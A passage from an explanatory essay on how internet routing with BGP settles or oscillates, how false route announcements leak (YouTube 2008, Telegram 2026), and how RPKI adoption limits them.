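2. A neighbour that accepts the route adds its own number to the path and may announce the result to its own neighbours.
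3. A network that receives several routes to the same block picks one by its own rules. It rejects any path that already contains its own number, which prevents loops.

Networks on the internet route traffic in their own interest. A customer pays its provider to carry traffic, while two peers exchange their customers' traffic for free. A network therefore earns money from routes through customers, pays for routes through providers, and has no reason to carry traffic between two of its providers.

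These selfish preferences help make routing stable. Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, prove that routes always settle if networks prefer customer routes to all others, carry traffic only for their customers, and are never their own indirect providers. Customer routes run down through the hierarchy of providers and customers, so they settle from the bottom up. The other networks then choose among routes from peers and providers, which settle from the top down. Routes settle regardless of the order in which messages arrive, and they settle again after a link fails.

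Gao and Rexford considered a registry of every network's preferences as an alternative. They rejected it because companies may refuse to reveal their preferences or keep them up to date, and because checking the registry for conflicts is NP-complete. Even a set of preferences that passed the check could fail after a link broke.

Settled routes need not be good for everyone. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) shows that BGP searches for an equilibrium rather than the best routes overall. A packet may take a long detour because a shorter route would cost a network operator money.

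### Preferences that form a circle

Without such rules, routes may never settle. Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to the same destination. A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A, but each does so only when the next network uses its direct link.

1. All three start with their direct links. A switches to the route through B.
2. B switches to the route through C. This removes the route A was using, so A goes back to its direct link.
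3. C switches to the route through A, so B goes back to its direct link.
4. A switches to the route through B again, and C goes back to its direct link. This is the same situation as after step 1, so the cycle repeats.

Changing the order of the moves doesn't help. Each network takes the detour exactly when the next one goes direct, so a stable outcome would have to alternate between the two choices around a ring of three, which is impossible. Under Gao and Rexford's rules the circle can't arise, because it would require A to be B's provider, B to be C's, and C to be A's.

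*Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (Varadhan, Govindan and Estrin, 1996) showed that such cycles are possible, at a time when most people believed that BGP always settled. Griffin and colleagues add that a single link failure can leave a stable network with no stable routes. In 2002 they didn't know whether conflicts like these had caused any of the instability seen on the internet. Gao and Rexford think ordinary commercial practice may explain why the problem hadn't appeared.

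### An oscillation that a wider view cures

Engineers have observed routers switching endlessly between routes inside individual networks, where all the routers belong to one company. *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) Persistent Route Oscillation Condition* (McPherson, Gill and colleagues, 2002) traces this to routers that see only some of the available routes. To reduce the number of messages, large networks often have regional routers that tell each other only about the route they currently prefer.

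In one example, three routes lead to a destination. Two go through different entrances to the same neighbouring company, which asks others to use the second entrance. The third goes through another company. The routers follow the request when they see both entrances, and otherwise take the route with the lowest internal routing metric.

1. The western router sees the first entrance, at a cost of 4, and the other company's route, at 5. It picks the first entrance and reports it.
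2. The eastern router knows about the second entrance. It obeys the company's request, picks that entrance and reports it.
3. The western router now has to rule out the first entrance. The second would cost it 13, so it switches to the other company's route.
4. The eastern router finds that this route costs it 6, compared with 12 for the second entrance. It switches too and stops reporting the second entrance.
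5. The western router can no longer see the second entrance, so it returns to the first.

If both routers saw all three routes, both would choose the other company's route and stay with it, even with their preferences unchanged. This is unusually clear evidence from working systems that a partial view can cause a failure.

Showing every route to every router takes too many messages in a large network, so McPherson and colleagues recommend adjusting the internal routing metrics instead. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, later chose a compromise. Its *Solutions for BGP Persistent Route Oscillation* (2016) specifies which additional routes the routers should share to stop the oscillation.

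### False routes that escape

BGP announcements contain no proof that the sender holds the addresses. A network that announces someone else's addresses can attract traffic meant for the real holder, and its neighbours may pass the false route on. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced some of YouTube's addresses to block the site inside Pakistan, but the route leaked and disrupted YouTube around the world.

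The same thing happened on a smaller scale on June 16, 2026, when India ordered the messaging service Telegram blocked. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) describes how the Indian carrier Rcom announced several of Telegram's address ranges so that it could discard the traffic. The announcements leaked abroad. Telegram responded by announcing smaller ranges within its own, because routers prefer the most specific route. Hours later, Rcom announced the smaller ranges too.

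When a false route covers the same block of addresses as the real one, networks often choose whichever path is shorter, so the false route mainly diverts traffic from networks near its source. But because networks prefer routes for smaller blocks, every network that accepts a false route for part of the block will use it for those addresses, however far it is from the source.

Rcom's first false route reached only 1.6% of the sources that Madory monitors. He mostly credits a shared record of who may announce which addresses. He adds that the disruption would have stayed within India if Rcom's only international provider and two other Indian networks had used this record to reject false routes.

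### A shared record of who may announce what

The record, known as RPKI, contains signed statements in which the holder of an address block names the network allowed to announce it. Any network can download these statements and reject announcements that conflict with them. Each network still learns routes only from its neighbours, but it no longer has to trust them about which network may announce an address block.

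A global record is practical here because address holders, unlike queues or routes, rarely change. APNIC, the registry that allocates addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) that the whole record took up about 0.9 gigabytes at the end of 2025. A computer with four processor cores could check it in 35 seconds.

Coverage has risen quickly. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that the record first covered most routes for the older and more common type of address (IPv4) on May 1, 2024. *Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) found that by early 2026, 60.3% of routes agreed with the record, 2.0% conflicted with it, and 37.7% had no entry. *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (Ipregistry, 2026) uses a different count and puts coverage at 67.4% on June 29.

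Much of the latest growth came from China, where coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, according to *China Rolls out the ROAs* by the network-monitoring company Kentik. Coverage in South Korea was still close to zero.

An entry in the record has an effect only if other networks reject the routes that conflict with it. Enough large networks now reject these routes that, by Kentik's measurements, they rarely reach more than a third of the internet. Rejecting them also protects the customers of networks that don't check, as long as a network further up the path does.

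The record has also created a new way for routing to fail. In January 2024, an intruder logged in to Orange España's registry account with the stolen password "ripeadmin" and changed the company's entries (Kentik, 2025). Networks that checked the record then rejected many of Orange España's real routes, and its customers lost service. Networks that ignored the record would have kept those routes.

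Checking which network announced an address block doesn't verify the rest of the path. An attacker can claim to be one hop away from the rightful holder, and the announcement will still match the record. A newer kind of entry lists each network's providers, so others can spot paths that conflict with those business relationships. APNIC reports that only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026.

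### The comparison that is usually missing

Measuring the optimality gap in any of these systems would require a fully informed version to compare with the local one. Nobody can give a starling a view of its whole flock. The Pittsburgh team could have tried a central controller on the same streets but didn't. For the internet, it isn't clear what a central planner should maximize, because network operators have different goals and keep their preferences private. The oscillating routers come closest to such a comparison, but they show only that a wider view makes routes stable, and nobody measured how good those routes are.

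Published cases are also a biased sample. When a provider in Brazil leaked a block on the social network X, other networks filtered out nearly all the false routes, and Madory suggests that this is why few people heard of it. A count of famous outages therefore makes local routing look worse than it is. Published trials of new traffic systems may be biased the other way, since developers have more reason to publish a success than a failure. Continuous monitoring avoids some of this bias because it records conflicting routes whether or not anyone loses service. However, the 2.0% of routes that conflicted with the record in early 2026 includes honest mistakes as well as false announcements.
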